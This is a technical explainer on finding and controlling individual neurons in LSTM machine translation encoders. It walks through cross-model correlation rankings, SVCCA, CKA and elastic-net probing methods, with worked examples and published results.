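# Finding and controlling important neurons in LSTM machine translation encoders

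## What is a neuron in an LSTM translation model, and why study one at a time?

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network, trained on sentences paired with their translations, to turn text in one language into text in another. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute studied whether individual units inside such networks matter and what those units respond to. The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997 that processes a sentence one word at a time. Transformers have since replaced them in most translation systems.

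The same six people wrote both main papers. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) compared units across separately trained models, then altered single units to change the tense, number or gender of a translation. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) also ranked units using a classifier that predicts grammatical labels. Part of the work relied on a hypothesis from research on vision networks that separately trained models develop similar units. Later work on transformers called a broader version of this claim universality.

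### From a sentence to a row of vectors

A translation model of that period has an encoder, which turns each word of the source sentence into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a decoder, which produces the translation word by word from those vectors. Early versions compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations were worse for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept one vector per source word and used a mechanism called attention to give the decoder a new mixture of them at every step.

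In attention, a small network scores every source vector against the decoder's current state before the decoder produces each target word. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives weights that add up to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted sum of the source vectors. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark by hand which source word goes with which target word.

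The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues consists of two recurrent networks, one running left to right and the other right to left. Each word's vector joins the two networks' outputs end to end, so it carries information from both sides of the word. The networks used simpler gated units than LSTMs, but the same arrangement works with LSTMs. The decoder gets its information about the source sentence through these vectors, which is useful for studying neurons because changing a number in a vector may change the translation.

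### One step of an LSTM

At each word, an LSTM layer combines the current input x with its own output from the previous word, h_prev. It also carries a memory vector c from word to word. In the plain form the step is:

```
i = σ(W_i x + R_i h_prev + b_i)        input gate
f = σ(W_f x + R_f h_prev + b_f)        forget gate
o = σ(W_o x + R_o h_prev + b_o)        output gate
g = tanh(W_g x + R_g h_prev + b_g)     candidate
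c = f * c_prev + i * g                 memory
h = o * tanh(c)                        output
```

Training sets the matrices W and R and the vectors b. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and the star multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate value of one lets everything through. A value near zero lets almost nothing through. If one coordinate of the memory is 0.5, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.2 and its candidate is −1, then the new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.25. With an output gate of 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.25), or about 0.12.

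Some versions, including the one in *LSTM* (2015), also feed the memory into the gates through "peephole" weights, one per unit and gate. The arguments below also apply to these versions, with small changes.

A neuron, in this work, is one coordinate of h. Its activation on a word is the value of that coordinate, between −1 and 1, when the encoder has processed the word. The same word can get different activations in different places, because h depends on the surrounding sentence as well as on the word. Running the encoder over a test set of T words gives a series of T activations for each neuron, and both papers compare neurons by comparing these series.

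### Correlation and BLEU

The group compared two neurons using the Pearson correlation coefficient, ρ. Once each neuron's mean is subtracted from its values, ρ is the sum of the word-by-word products of the two resulting series, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. It lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose neuron A takes the values 0.8, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.4 on four words, and neuron B takes 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. A's mean is 0.2 and B's is 0. The products of their deviations from these means add up to 0.44, and the squared deviations add up to 1.04 for A and 0.20 for B. The correlation is therefore ρ = 0.44 / √(1.04 × 0.20), or about 0.96. B varies much less than A, but the correlation is still high because the two rise and fall together and correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every sign in B were flipped, ρ would be about −0.96. Four words are too few for a real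 comparison, since unrelated neurons would often correlate strongly by chance.

BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human reference. It calculates what share of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. For example, if the reference is "the committee supported the efforts of the authorities" and the output has "supports" instead of "supported", the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, their geometric mean is 0.59, and the score is 59.

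One wrong tense has lowered the score by 41 points, to 59, though a reader would call the translation nearly right. The effects of single errors like this average out over a whole test set, where scores are usually well below 59 anyway. On English to French, Bahdanau and colleagues reported 17.82 for a model without attention and 26.75 for one with it, both trained on sentences of up to 50 words. A gap of about nine points was therefore a major advance.

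### Why one coordinate can mean something

A network need not store anything recognisable in a single coordinate. For example, if a network has two linear layers in a row, f(x) = W₂W₁x, we can apply any rotation O to the vector between them and have the second layer undo it. The output stays the same, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that an individual neuron in such a network could represent any feature. The coordinates of word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, are arbitrary in the same way. By contrast, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says a network has a "privileged basis" when something about the architecture makes features tend to line up with the coordinates.

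An LSTM has such a basis because of how each layer produces h. Each coordinate has its own memory and its own gates. Suppose that at some word one unit's forget gate is at 0.9 and another's is at 0.1. A rotated coordinate would mix the two memories, and a single forget gate cannot keep one part while letting the other fade. The tanh also depends on the choice of coordinates. Applying it to the vector (2, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.68, 0.68), while rotating first gives (0.89, 0.89). Everything that uses h afterwards (the R matrices at the next word, the layer above, the attention mechanism) could absorb a rotation, because it begins by multiplying h by learned weights or averaging it.

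Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps, applied before a coordinatewise function of this kind, have the same effect as some linear map applied after it. For the logistic function, only reorderings of the coordinates qualify. In small image classifiers with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, they also transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than the reorderings and positive rescalings that ReLU allows. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, likewise notes that arbitrary rotations are not exact symmetries of simple recurrent networks with tanh units. Dräger's experiments don't include LSTMs, so for LSTMs the argument relies on the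 equations above.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, provided that each neuron's weights and biases move with it. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what has to move: the rows of the four W matrices and the four R matrices, the bias entries, the columns of the four R matrices, and the matching columns in the next layer. For the top layer of a translation encoder, the attention weights take the place of that next layer. A layer of 500 neurons has 500! possible orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. Neuron 17 in one trained model therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, and matching neurons across models requires comparing their activations.

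The sign of a neuron is just as arbitrary. If we negate one unit's candidate weights (its rows of W_g and R_g and its entry of b_g), its candidate g changes sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), while its gates stay the same. If the memory starts at zero, the update c = f * c_prev + i * g then gives a memory of the opposite sign at every word, and the output h = o * tanh(c) changes sign too.

Suppose we also negate every weight that multiplies this output, which means its column in all four R matrices and in any later weight matrix applied to h. The two minus signs cancel, so the rest of the network receives the same values as before. (The weight from the unit's output to its own candidate is in both the negated row and the negated column, so it changes sign twice and keeps its original value. If the system copies the encoder's final state into the decoder unit by unit, the decoder unit that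 receives this state needs the same sign changes.) The network computes the same function, but this neuron's activations have the opposite sign. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) gives the corresponding argument for feed-forward networks with odd activation functions (negating the input negates the output).

A neuron that has positive activations on plural nouns in one model may match a neuron that has negative activations on them in another. A fair comparison therefore has to count a correlation of −0.96 as just as strong a match as 0.96.

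None of this guarantees that single neurons mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that features often do not align with a privileged basis, and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* concludes from experiments with rotated layers that networks do not need any particular basis to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM's equations show that it is reasonable to examine its coordinates one by one, but experiments are needed to find out whether doing so reveals anything.

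### Localised or distributed?

By 2018 researchers knew that translation models learn a good deal of grammar without being taught it. The usual evidence came from probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to test what information they contain. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained LSTM translation models, froze the encoder, and trained a small classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the encoder's vector for that word. Measured against hand-checked labels, the classifier was 93.66% accurate for an Arabic-to-English model that built its representation of each word from characters, compared with 80.31% for one that took whole words as units.

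The probes predicted part of speech more accurately from the first encoder layer than from the second, even though adding the second layer improved the word-based model's Arabic-to-Hebrew translations by 1.11 BLEU points. Belinkov and colleagues took this as a sign that lower layers represent word structure, while higher layers represent more of the meaning.

But such a probe receives the whole vector. If it can distinguish past from present tense, we can't tell from its accuracy whether one neuron encodes tense or four hundred neurons each encode a small part of it. Bau and colleagues named this as one limitation of the approach. The other was that it needs labelled data, which restricts the search to properties that somebody has already annotated.

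Earlier work had hinted that some information sits in single units. Shi, Knight and Yuret, in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), found units in translation models that track length. Bau and colleagues also cite language models with a neuron for brackets and another for sentiment, as well as work on vision networks that had cast doubt on the importance of individual units. These isolated findings left open how much of what a translation encoder represents is localised in single units and how much is distributed over the vector. The answer could well differ between properties. It also matters in practice, because an engineer could correct the gender of a translated noun more easily by adjusting five numbers than five hundred.

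### The models in the two studies

| | Bau and colleagues | Dalvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | ICLR 2019 | AAAI 2019 |
| Translation pairs | English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, plus English into English | English to French, French to English, German to English |
| Models | Three per pair, 18 in all | Three per pair |
| Training text | United Nations documents, 500,000 sentences per model | United Nations documents for French; data from the IWSLT translation campaign for German; each pair's data split into three equal parts |
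| Architecture | Two-layer LSTM encoder-decoder with attention, 500 dimensions | Two-layer bidirectional LSTM with attention, 500-dimensional states |
| Neurons studied | 500, from the encoder's top layer | 2,000, from the encoder |
| Other models | None | One-directional LSTM language models, trained on the source side of the same text |

The models studied by Bau and colleagues include English-to-English ones, which only have to copy their input. If a neuron appears in all the translation models but not in the copying models, it probably has something to do with translating. A small network builds the models' word vectors from characters, so a neuron can respond to an ending such as "-ed" as well as to the whole word.

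Dalvi and colleagues kept the settings identical within each language pair and varied only the training data and the random starting weights. Their language models predict the next word instead of translating, which allows a comparison between tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the language models process text in one direction, while the translation encoders process it in both.

The studies examined different numbers of neurons, which matters when comparing their results. Dalvi and colleagues describe 50 neurons as 2.5% of their total, which implies a total of 2,000 (two layers × two directions × 500 coordinates). Bau and colleagues examined 500 neurons, so 50 neurons make up 10% of their total.

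## How does correlation between separately trained models rank neurons?

The idea of comparing units across networks came from image recognition. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on the ImageNet photograph collection, using almost the same design as AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether they had learned the same features.

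They ran the networks over the validation images, recorded each unit's activations, and calculated the correlation between every unit in a layer of one network and every unit in the same layer of another. They then paired the units in two ways. In a semi-matching, each unit is paired with the unit in the other network that correlates with it most strongly, so several units can have the same match. In a one-to-one matching, no two units can have the same match, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation.

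In the first layer, the two methods gave most units the same partner. The best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Where the methods gave different partners, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that this could happen if, for example, one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, which leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. Good matches were also scarcer in deeper layers. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

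A unit without a close match in the other network may still have its information there, spread across several units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from all the units of the other, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, a penalty that left mostly zero weights raised the average prediction error from 0.170 to 0.172. A somewhat stronger penalty used an average of only 4.7 units to predict each unit, with an error of 0.235, and the heaviest penalty they tried raised the error to 0.517. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units gave a similar trade-off. For the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and it was unclear whether the networks had learned different things or the map had trained badly.

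Li and colleagues also clustered units from both networks by their correlations. Some clusters had more units from one network than the other. In one, four units from the first network and three from the second all responded to green objects. They concluded that networks share small subspaces (sets of directions in the space of activations) but not the particular units that span them. In the first two layers, some information seemed to be encoded in single units and some in small groups.

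### From shared neurons to important ones

These results showed that some units recur across networks, but not that the recurring units matter more than the others. Li and colleagues left that question for future work, asking how removing the rare, poorly matched filters would affect performance.

Bau and colleagues hypothesized that different translation models learn similar properties, so similar important neurons should emerge in each of them. Dalvi and colleagues made the same assumption. It is plausible because a neuron that arises only by accident in one training run is unlikely to appear again in a model with different starting weights and training sentences. If it does, it probably reflects something about the task or the text.

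A property that separately trained models all capture need not be useful. A recurrent network can easily keep a rough count of the words since the start of the sentence, for example, and every model might do so whether or not the decoder needs the count. A property that matters a great deal could also sit in one neuron in one model and be spread across thirty in the next, in which case no single neuron would have a good match. Correlation therefore only provides a list of candidates, and both papers tested their lists by erasing neurons and measuring the damage.

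### MaxCorr and MinCorr

Write x[m,i] for the series of activations of neuron i in model m over the test words, and ρ for the Pearson correlation. Bau and colleagues define their first two scores as follows:

```
MaxCorr(m,i) =  max     max  |ρ(x[m,i], x[m',j])|
               m' ≠ m    j

MinCorr(m,i) =  min     max  |ρ(x[m,i], x[m',j])|
               m' ≠ m    j
```

MaxCorr and MinCorr both use the semi-matching of Li and colleagues, with an absolute value added. For each neuron in model m, they find the neuron j in every other model m' that has the largest absolute correlation with it. This gives the neuron one number per other model. MaxCorr uses the largest as the neuron's score and MinCorr uses the smallest. Each method sorts the neurons of model m from the highest score to the lowest.

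In an invented example with three models, neurons A and B are both in the first model. A correlates at 0.9 with its best match in the second model and at 0.2 with its best match in the third. For B, these correlations are 0.6 and 0.55. MaxCorr takes the higher value for each neuron, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so A ranks first. MinCorr takes the lower value, 0.2 for A and 0.55 for B, so B ranks first. One very good match is enough for a high MaxCorr, while a high MinCorr requires a reasonable match in every other model.

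MinCorr therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. Bau and colleagues took one neuron that tracks verb tense in an English-to-Arabic model and listed its best match in each of their 17 other models. The strongest correlation is −0.69, with a neuron in an English-to-French model, and the weakest is −0.03, in a model that only copies English, so the neuron's MaxCorr is 0.69 and its MinCorr is 0.03. Without the three copying models, its MinCorr would be 0.18, from an English-to-Chinese model. A neuron that tracks a property only some target languages require will score low on MinCorr whenever the comparison includes models for the other languages.

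### LinReg

The third method compares a neuron with the whole vector of another model at once. It fits a linear regression that predicts the neuron's activation on each word t from all the activations in the other model on the same word, then ranks neurons by the mean squared error, smallest first:

```
LinReg(m,i) = min   (1/T) Σ ( x[m,i](t) − w · x[m'](t) − b )²
              w, b         t
```

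For example, suppose that another model has two uncorrelated neurons, u and v, each with variance 1, and that our neuron equals (u + v)/√2. Our neuron also has variance 1, and its covariance with each of the two is 1/√2, so its correlation with each is about 0.71. MaxCorr therefore gives it a middling score, but a regression that weights u and v by 1/√2 each predicts it perfectly.

The gap widens as more neurons share the information. If our neuron is the scaled sum of 25 uncorrelated neurons, each correlates with it at only 1/√25, or 0.2. MaxCorr would rank our neuron near the bottom unless it has a better match elsewhere, while LinReg would still rank it at the top.

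### SVCCA

LinReg still starts from a single neuron in the model whose neurons it ranks. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) instead compares directions, which are weighted sums of neurons, such as 0.8 times neuron 12 minus 0.6 times neuron 40. Its method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, has two steps.

The first step finds the directions along which each model's activations vary most and keeps just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. If a small layer had four directions with 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the variance, it would keep the first three. Raghu and colleagues included this step because many low-variance directions in a trained network are mostly noise.

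The second step is canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s. Let X and Y hold the retained components of the two models, with covariance matrices Σ_XX and Σ_YY and cross-covariance Σ_XY. The technique finds the pair of directions a and b with the highest possible correlation:

```
ρ₁ = max    aᵀ Σ_XY b / √( aᵀ Σ_XX a · bᵀ Σ_YY b )
     a, b
```

It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives a series of paired directions with coefficients ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ ρ₃ ≥ ... Bau and colleagues applied both steps to each pair of translation models and ranked the directions by their coefficients, so this method does not rank neurons.

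Suppose one model has the neurons u and v from the earlier example, and another has p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2. The two models contain the same information in different coordinates, but each neuron's best match in the other model has a correlation of only 0.71 in absolute value. Because p + q is a multiple of u and p − q is a multiple of v, canonical correlation analysis finds two pairs of directions with a correlation of 1. The two pairs are tied, so their coefficients can't be used to rank one direction above the other.

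The four methods make different assumptions about where shared information sits:

| Method | In the model being ranked | In the other models |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | One neuron | One neuron in at least one model |
| MinCorr | One neuron | One neuron in every model |
| LinReg | One neuron | Any number of neurons in another model |
| SVCCA | Any number of neurons | Any number of neurons in another model |

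The lists also differ in redundancy, which affects any comparison between them. SVCCA directions are uncorrelated with one another, so each one adds information that the others lack. In the other three lists, five near-copies of one neuron would rank close together, so the top 50 neurons may contain much less separate information than 50 uncorrelated neurons would.

### The missing absolute value

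The formula that Dalvi and colleagues print for their cross-model score is almost the same as MaxCorr, but it takes the maximum of ρ instead of |ρ|. A match with a neuron of opposite sign therefore doesn't raise a neuron's score. Such matches should be common because the sign of an LSTM neuron is arbitrary, and the list of matches for the tense neuron suggests that they are, since 12 of the 17 correlations are negative.

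The harm this does depends on the number of models. Suppose a neuron has a perfect counterpart in every other model, and each counterpart is equally likely to correlate positively or negatively with it. Dalvi and colleagues trained three models per language pair, which leaves two others to compare with, so both counterparts would have the wrong sign in a quarter of cases. The neuron's score would then come from an unrelated neuron that happens to correlate positively. With 17 other models, the probability that all the counterparts have the wrong sign is 1 in 131,072. The tense neuron would have scored 0.66 instead of 0.69.

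So if Dalvi and colleagues' code follows the printed formula, their ranking may have placed some widely shared neurons much too low. Li and colleagues also used signed correlations, but with good reason, because their units can't take negative values and so a network can't replace a unit with its negative. SVCCA also avoids the problem, because reversing a direction turns a correlation of −1 into 1.

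### Quiet neurons in LinReg

Mean squared error depends on how much a neuron varies, as well as on how well the regression predicts it. In an invented example, neuron C has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance is 0.25, and the regression explains 90% of it, which leaves an error of 0.025. Neuron D has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is 0.01, and the regression explains none of it, which leaves an error of 0.01. LinReg ranks D above C because its error is lower, although the other model contains nearly everything about C and nothing about D. A neuron that always outputs zero would have no error and would rank first.

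Dividing each error by the neuron's variance would fix this. Li and colleagues did something equivalent in their regressions by rescaling every unit to the same standard deviation before fitting, because units with large activations would otherwise have dominated the result.

The flaw didn't ruin LinReg's ranking, at least in the English-to-Spanish model whose top neurons Bau and colleagues list. Four of LinReg's top ten neurons were also in the top ten for MaxCorr, which is unaffected by scale. Two random lists of ten neurons out of 500 would share 0.2 neurons on average. But a neuron that varies little probably has less effect on the decoder, so a few such neurons near the top would make LinReg look worse in an erasure test than it should.

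### How high would the best match be by chance?

A neuron's MaxCorr score is the largest of thousands of correlations. In Bau and colleagues' collection, each neuron is compared with 8,500 others, 500 from each of 17 other models. Even if all of them were unrelated to it, the best match would still correlate with it somewhat by chance.

If activations were independent from word to word, the correlation between two unrelated neurons over T words would typically differ from zero by about 1/√T. The largest of 500 such correlations, ignoring sign, would typically be about 3.2 times as big, and the largest of 8,500 about 3.9 times. With 8,500 neurons to compare against, the best match from noise alone would therefore be about 0.39 on a 100-word text and 0.04 on a 10,000-word text. Regression has a similar problem, since 500 unrelated neurons would explain about 5% of a neuron's variance on 10,000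 words if the regression were fitted and tested on the same words. This kind of sampling noise is a minor concern when the test set is long.

The larger difficulty is that all the models process the same text, so neurons that encode different things can still correlate. Suppose 5% of the words are commas and another 4% are other punctuation marks. If a neuron in one model is 1 on commas and 0 elsewhere, and a neuron in another model is 1 on all punctuation and 0 elsewhere, their correlation is 0.73, though the second would be a poor substitute for the first. Neurons that drift slowly upwards or downwards over a sentence will also correlate with each other, whatever else they do. Using more text doesn't reduce these correlations.

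Neither paper subtracts a baseline from its correlation scores. One possible baseline is each neuron's best match in an encoder with random, untrained weights. Later work on transformers used a randomly rotated version of the other model. Leaving out the baseline probably affects the ranking, because the baseline is probably higher for some neurons than for others. Slowly drifting neurons are likely to gain the most from the omission.

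A little evidence suggests that the baseline can be low. The best match for the tense neuron in one of the copying models had a correlation of only 0.03, so searching 500 neurons doesn't always find a sizeable correlation, but this is only one neuron in one comparison. Without a baseline, a MaxCorr of 0.5 is hard to interpret as a degree of sharing, though it may still be useful for ranking neurons.

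### Do the models have to be independent?

Bau and colleagues also calculated MaxCorr by comparing the final version of a model with versions saved earlier in the same training run. For an English-to-Spanish model, 8 of the top 10 neurons and 34 of the top 50 also appeared in the ranking based on separately trained models. For an English-to-Arabic model, the figures were 7 and 33. Two unrelated top-50 lists would share about five neurons.

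Because the two rankings agree, a researcher with only one training run can still rank neurons by comparing saved versions of that model. The agreement also makes it harder to explain why the method works, because saved versions of one model do not learn independently. A neuron correlates with its earlier versions mainly because it has stopped changing. Perhaps neurons that settle early tend to be the ones other models also learn. The rankings may also agree partly because both favour neurons with simple, strong patterns that are easy to correlate with.

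### Criticism of SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA mainly to measure how similar two layers are, by averaging the coefficients. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio pointed out that averaging gives every direction equal weight, although networks often perform well using only some of their directions. They compared networks, including LSTM language models, at various stages of training with their final state. Many coefficients kept changing long after performance had levelled off, which suggested that the corresponding directions were noise.

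To check this, they picked the 100 directions that had changed least between an early stage and the middle of training, and the 100 that had changed most. The first group remained stable for the rest of training, while the second kept varying. They then proposed a weighted average that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations. In a simulation with 200 artificial neurons, the plain average understated the similarity of two networks when most of the neurons were noise. SVCCA did better, and the weighted average did best.

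The main complaint doesn't apply to Bau and colleagues, because they sorted directions by their coefficients and never averaged them. Morcos and colleagues found that the best-matched directions were stable, which supports sorting them this way. Another concern is that canonical correlation ignores how much a direction varies. A direction with 0.2% of the variance and a coefficient of 0.95 would rank above one with 40% of the variance and a coefficient of 0.90, even though the larger direction probably has more influence on the decoder. The 99% cut removes only the very smallest directions.

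Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made a related objection and tested it. They trained ten identical image networks from different starting weights and asked whether each layer in one network was most similar to the same layer in another. SVCCA picked the right layer 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on whether they averaged the coefficients or their squares. Changing the 99% cut-off didn't help. Linear regression, with the error divided by the variance, managed 45.4%. Their own proposal, centred kernel alignment (CKA), reached 99.3%. For activation matrices X and Y, with the mean of each neuron subtracted, it is:

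```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It works like canonical correlation with each direction weighted by its variance in both models. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights agree mainly in their high-variance directions, so the weighting makes a large difference. They also compared trained networks with untrained ones, and found much lower similarity.

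The objection from Kornblith and colleagues has limits for translation encoders. It rests partly on a theorem that any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same result for every layer with at least as many neurons as data points. An encoder with 500 neurons, tested on many thousands of words, has far fewer neurons than data points. The objection also depends on the choice of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layer test on transformer encoders, all the measures passed. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) applied both SVCCA and CKA to recurrent networks trained on three small tasks, and both measures grouped the networks by architecture.

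According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA's value changes when a network duplicates a feature or rescales features unequally, so two networks can agree exactly on the essential content and still get a low score. CKA also gives one number for a whole layer, so it can't replace SVCCA for ranking directions.

The best direct evidence for that ranking comes from the original SVCCA experiments. Raghu and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons in an image network, kept only the part of its activity that lay along the top 25 SVCCA directions, and got nearly the same accuracy as with the full layer. Keeping random neurons, or the most active ones, required far more dimensions for the same accuracy. The experiments did not compare the top SVCCA directions with the 25 directions of highest variance, which can be found without a second model. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the success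 comes from agreement between networks and how much from keeping the directions in which the layer varies most.

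## How does linguistic correlation analysis find neurons for a grammatical property?

Linguistic correlation analysis starts from a known property, such as part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the property from the encoder's activations, then checked which neurons had the largest weights. Despite its name, the method doesn't calculate a correlation. They paired it with cross-model correlation, which needs no labels, so we can't tell from a high score what a neuron responds to.

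### Training the classifier

The method needs a text in which every word has a label. Dalvi and colleagues took 20,000 random sentences from the source side of the translation training data, plus 4,000 sentences from official test sets, and labelled them with standard automatic taggers, so the "correct" answers are the output of other programs. The taggers marked parts of speech in English, French and German. For French and German, they also added finer morphological tags, which distinguish, for example, singular from plural future verbs. For English, the researchers also used semantic tags such as "location" and "month of year", from an existing annotated collection of 54,000 sentences.

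They ran the frozen encoder over these sentences and recorded the 2,000 activations for each word as a vector z. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which has one weight for every combination of neuron and label. The score of a label l is the weighted sum θ_l · z, and the classifier turns the scores into probabilities:

```
P(l | x_i) = exp(θ_l · z_i) / Σ exp(θ_l' · z_i)
                              l'
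```

For example, if there are only two labels and a word gets a score of 2 for "verb" and 0 for "noun", the probability of "verb" is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

```
L(θ) = − Σ log P(l_i | x_i)  +  λ₁ ‖θ‖₁  +  λ₂ ‖θ‖₂²
         i
```

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct labels high probabilities. The other two terms penalise large weights, one through the sum of their absolute values, ‖θ‖₁ (the L1 penalty), and the other through the sum of their squares, ‖θ‖₂² (the L2 penalty). Statisticians call the combination an elastic net.

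### What the two penalties do

The L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. A neuron that hardly helps the classifier therefore ends up with a weight of about zero. The L2 penalty pushes in proportion to the weight, so it shrinks large weights a lot and barely affects small ones. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, L1 pushes harder on weights below 0.5 in absolute value and L2 pushes harder on larger ones.

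The L1 and L2 penalties also treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight (2 + 0) or the two split it evenly (1 + 1), so which neuron gets the weight is arbitrary. The L2 penalty is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight (2² + 0²) but 2 if they split it evenly (1² + 1²), so it favours an even split. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected some properties to be captured by a few focused neurons and others by groups of correlated ones.

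To set λ₁ and λ₂, they trained classifiers for English parts of speech with nine values of each, from 0 to 1. Without any penalty, accuracy was 94.01%. With λ₂ at zero, accuracy fell to 93.41% at λ₁ = 10⁻⁵, 90.87% at 10⁻⁴ and 47.73% at 10⁻². The L2 penalty reduced accuracy much less. With λ₁ at zero, accuracy was still 93.71% at λ₂ = 10⁻³. They chose 10⁻⁵ for both, which gave 93.40%, and used the same values for every other language, label set and model.

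This was partly a judgement call, because choosing by accuracy alone would mean using no penalty, and the grid doesn't measure how good the resulting neuron ranking is. The L2 penalty of 10⁻⁵ also had almost no effect on accuracy, so it's unclear how much it spread weight over correlated neurons.

### From weights to a ranking

For a single label, the method sorts the neurons by the absolute values of their weights. A large negative weight counts as much as a large positive one, because a neuron that reliably rules out a label is also informative.

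Suppose five neurons, A to E, have the weights 4, −3, 2, 1 and 0 for the label "noun". The absolute values add up to 10, which is the label's total weight mass. A has 40% of it, A and B together have 70%, and A, B and C have 90%. To select the important neurons for "noun", we choose a percentage and add neurons in order of absolute weight, largest first, until their combined share reaches it. At 50%, we select A and B.

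Ranking neurons for a whole set of labels requires merging the lists. The algorithm starts with a very low percentage, takes the top group for every label, and adds all of these neurons to the ranking. It then raises the percentage a little and adds any neurons that are new, until it reaches 100%. Here is the same example with a second label:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Share | Weight for "verb" | Share |
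|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| B | −3 | 30% | 1 | 10% |
| C | 2 | 20% | −6 | 60% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 2.5 | 25% |

If we go up in steps of 10%, A (for "noun") and C (for "verb") enter at the first step. Nothing changes until 50%, when B enters for "noun". At 70%, C's share is no longer enough for "verb", so E enters. D enters only at 100%. The merged ranking is A and C, then B, then E, then D. The published pseudocode doesn't specify an order for neurons that enter at the same step, such as A and C.

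The algorithm uses shares of each label's own mass, so every label's top neuron enters the ranking at the start, however rare the label is. A label whose weight is spread over many neurons also adds more of them early on. At 10%, a label with 100 equal weights adds ten neurons, while "verb" in the example adds one. The ranking therefore isn't designed to give the highest overall accuracy for a given number of neurons.

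### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested the rankings in two ways. In masking, they kept the trained classifier as it was and set all activations in the test data to zero except those of the top or bottom 10%, 15% or 20% of neurons. In retraining, they trained a new classifier on the selected neurons alone. These are the accuracies for the translation encoders, in per cent, with 10% of neurons (200 out of 2,000):

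| Labels | All neurons | Masking, top | Masking, bottom | Retraining, top | Retraining, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| French part of speech | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| French morphology | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
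| German morphology | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 79.3 | 75.4 |

The top neurons do better than the bottom ones in every row, but the gap depends heavily on the test. For English parts of speech, the gap is 54 points with masking and 8.5 with retraining.

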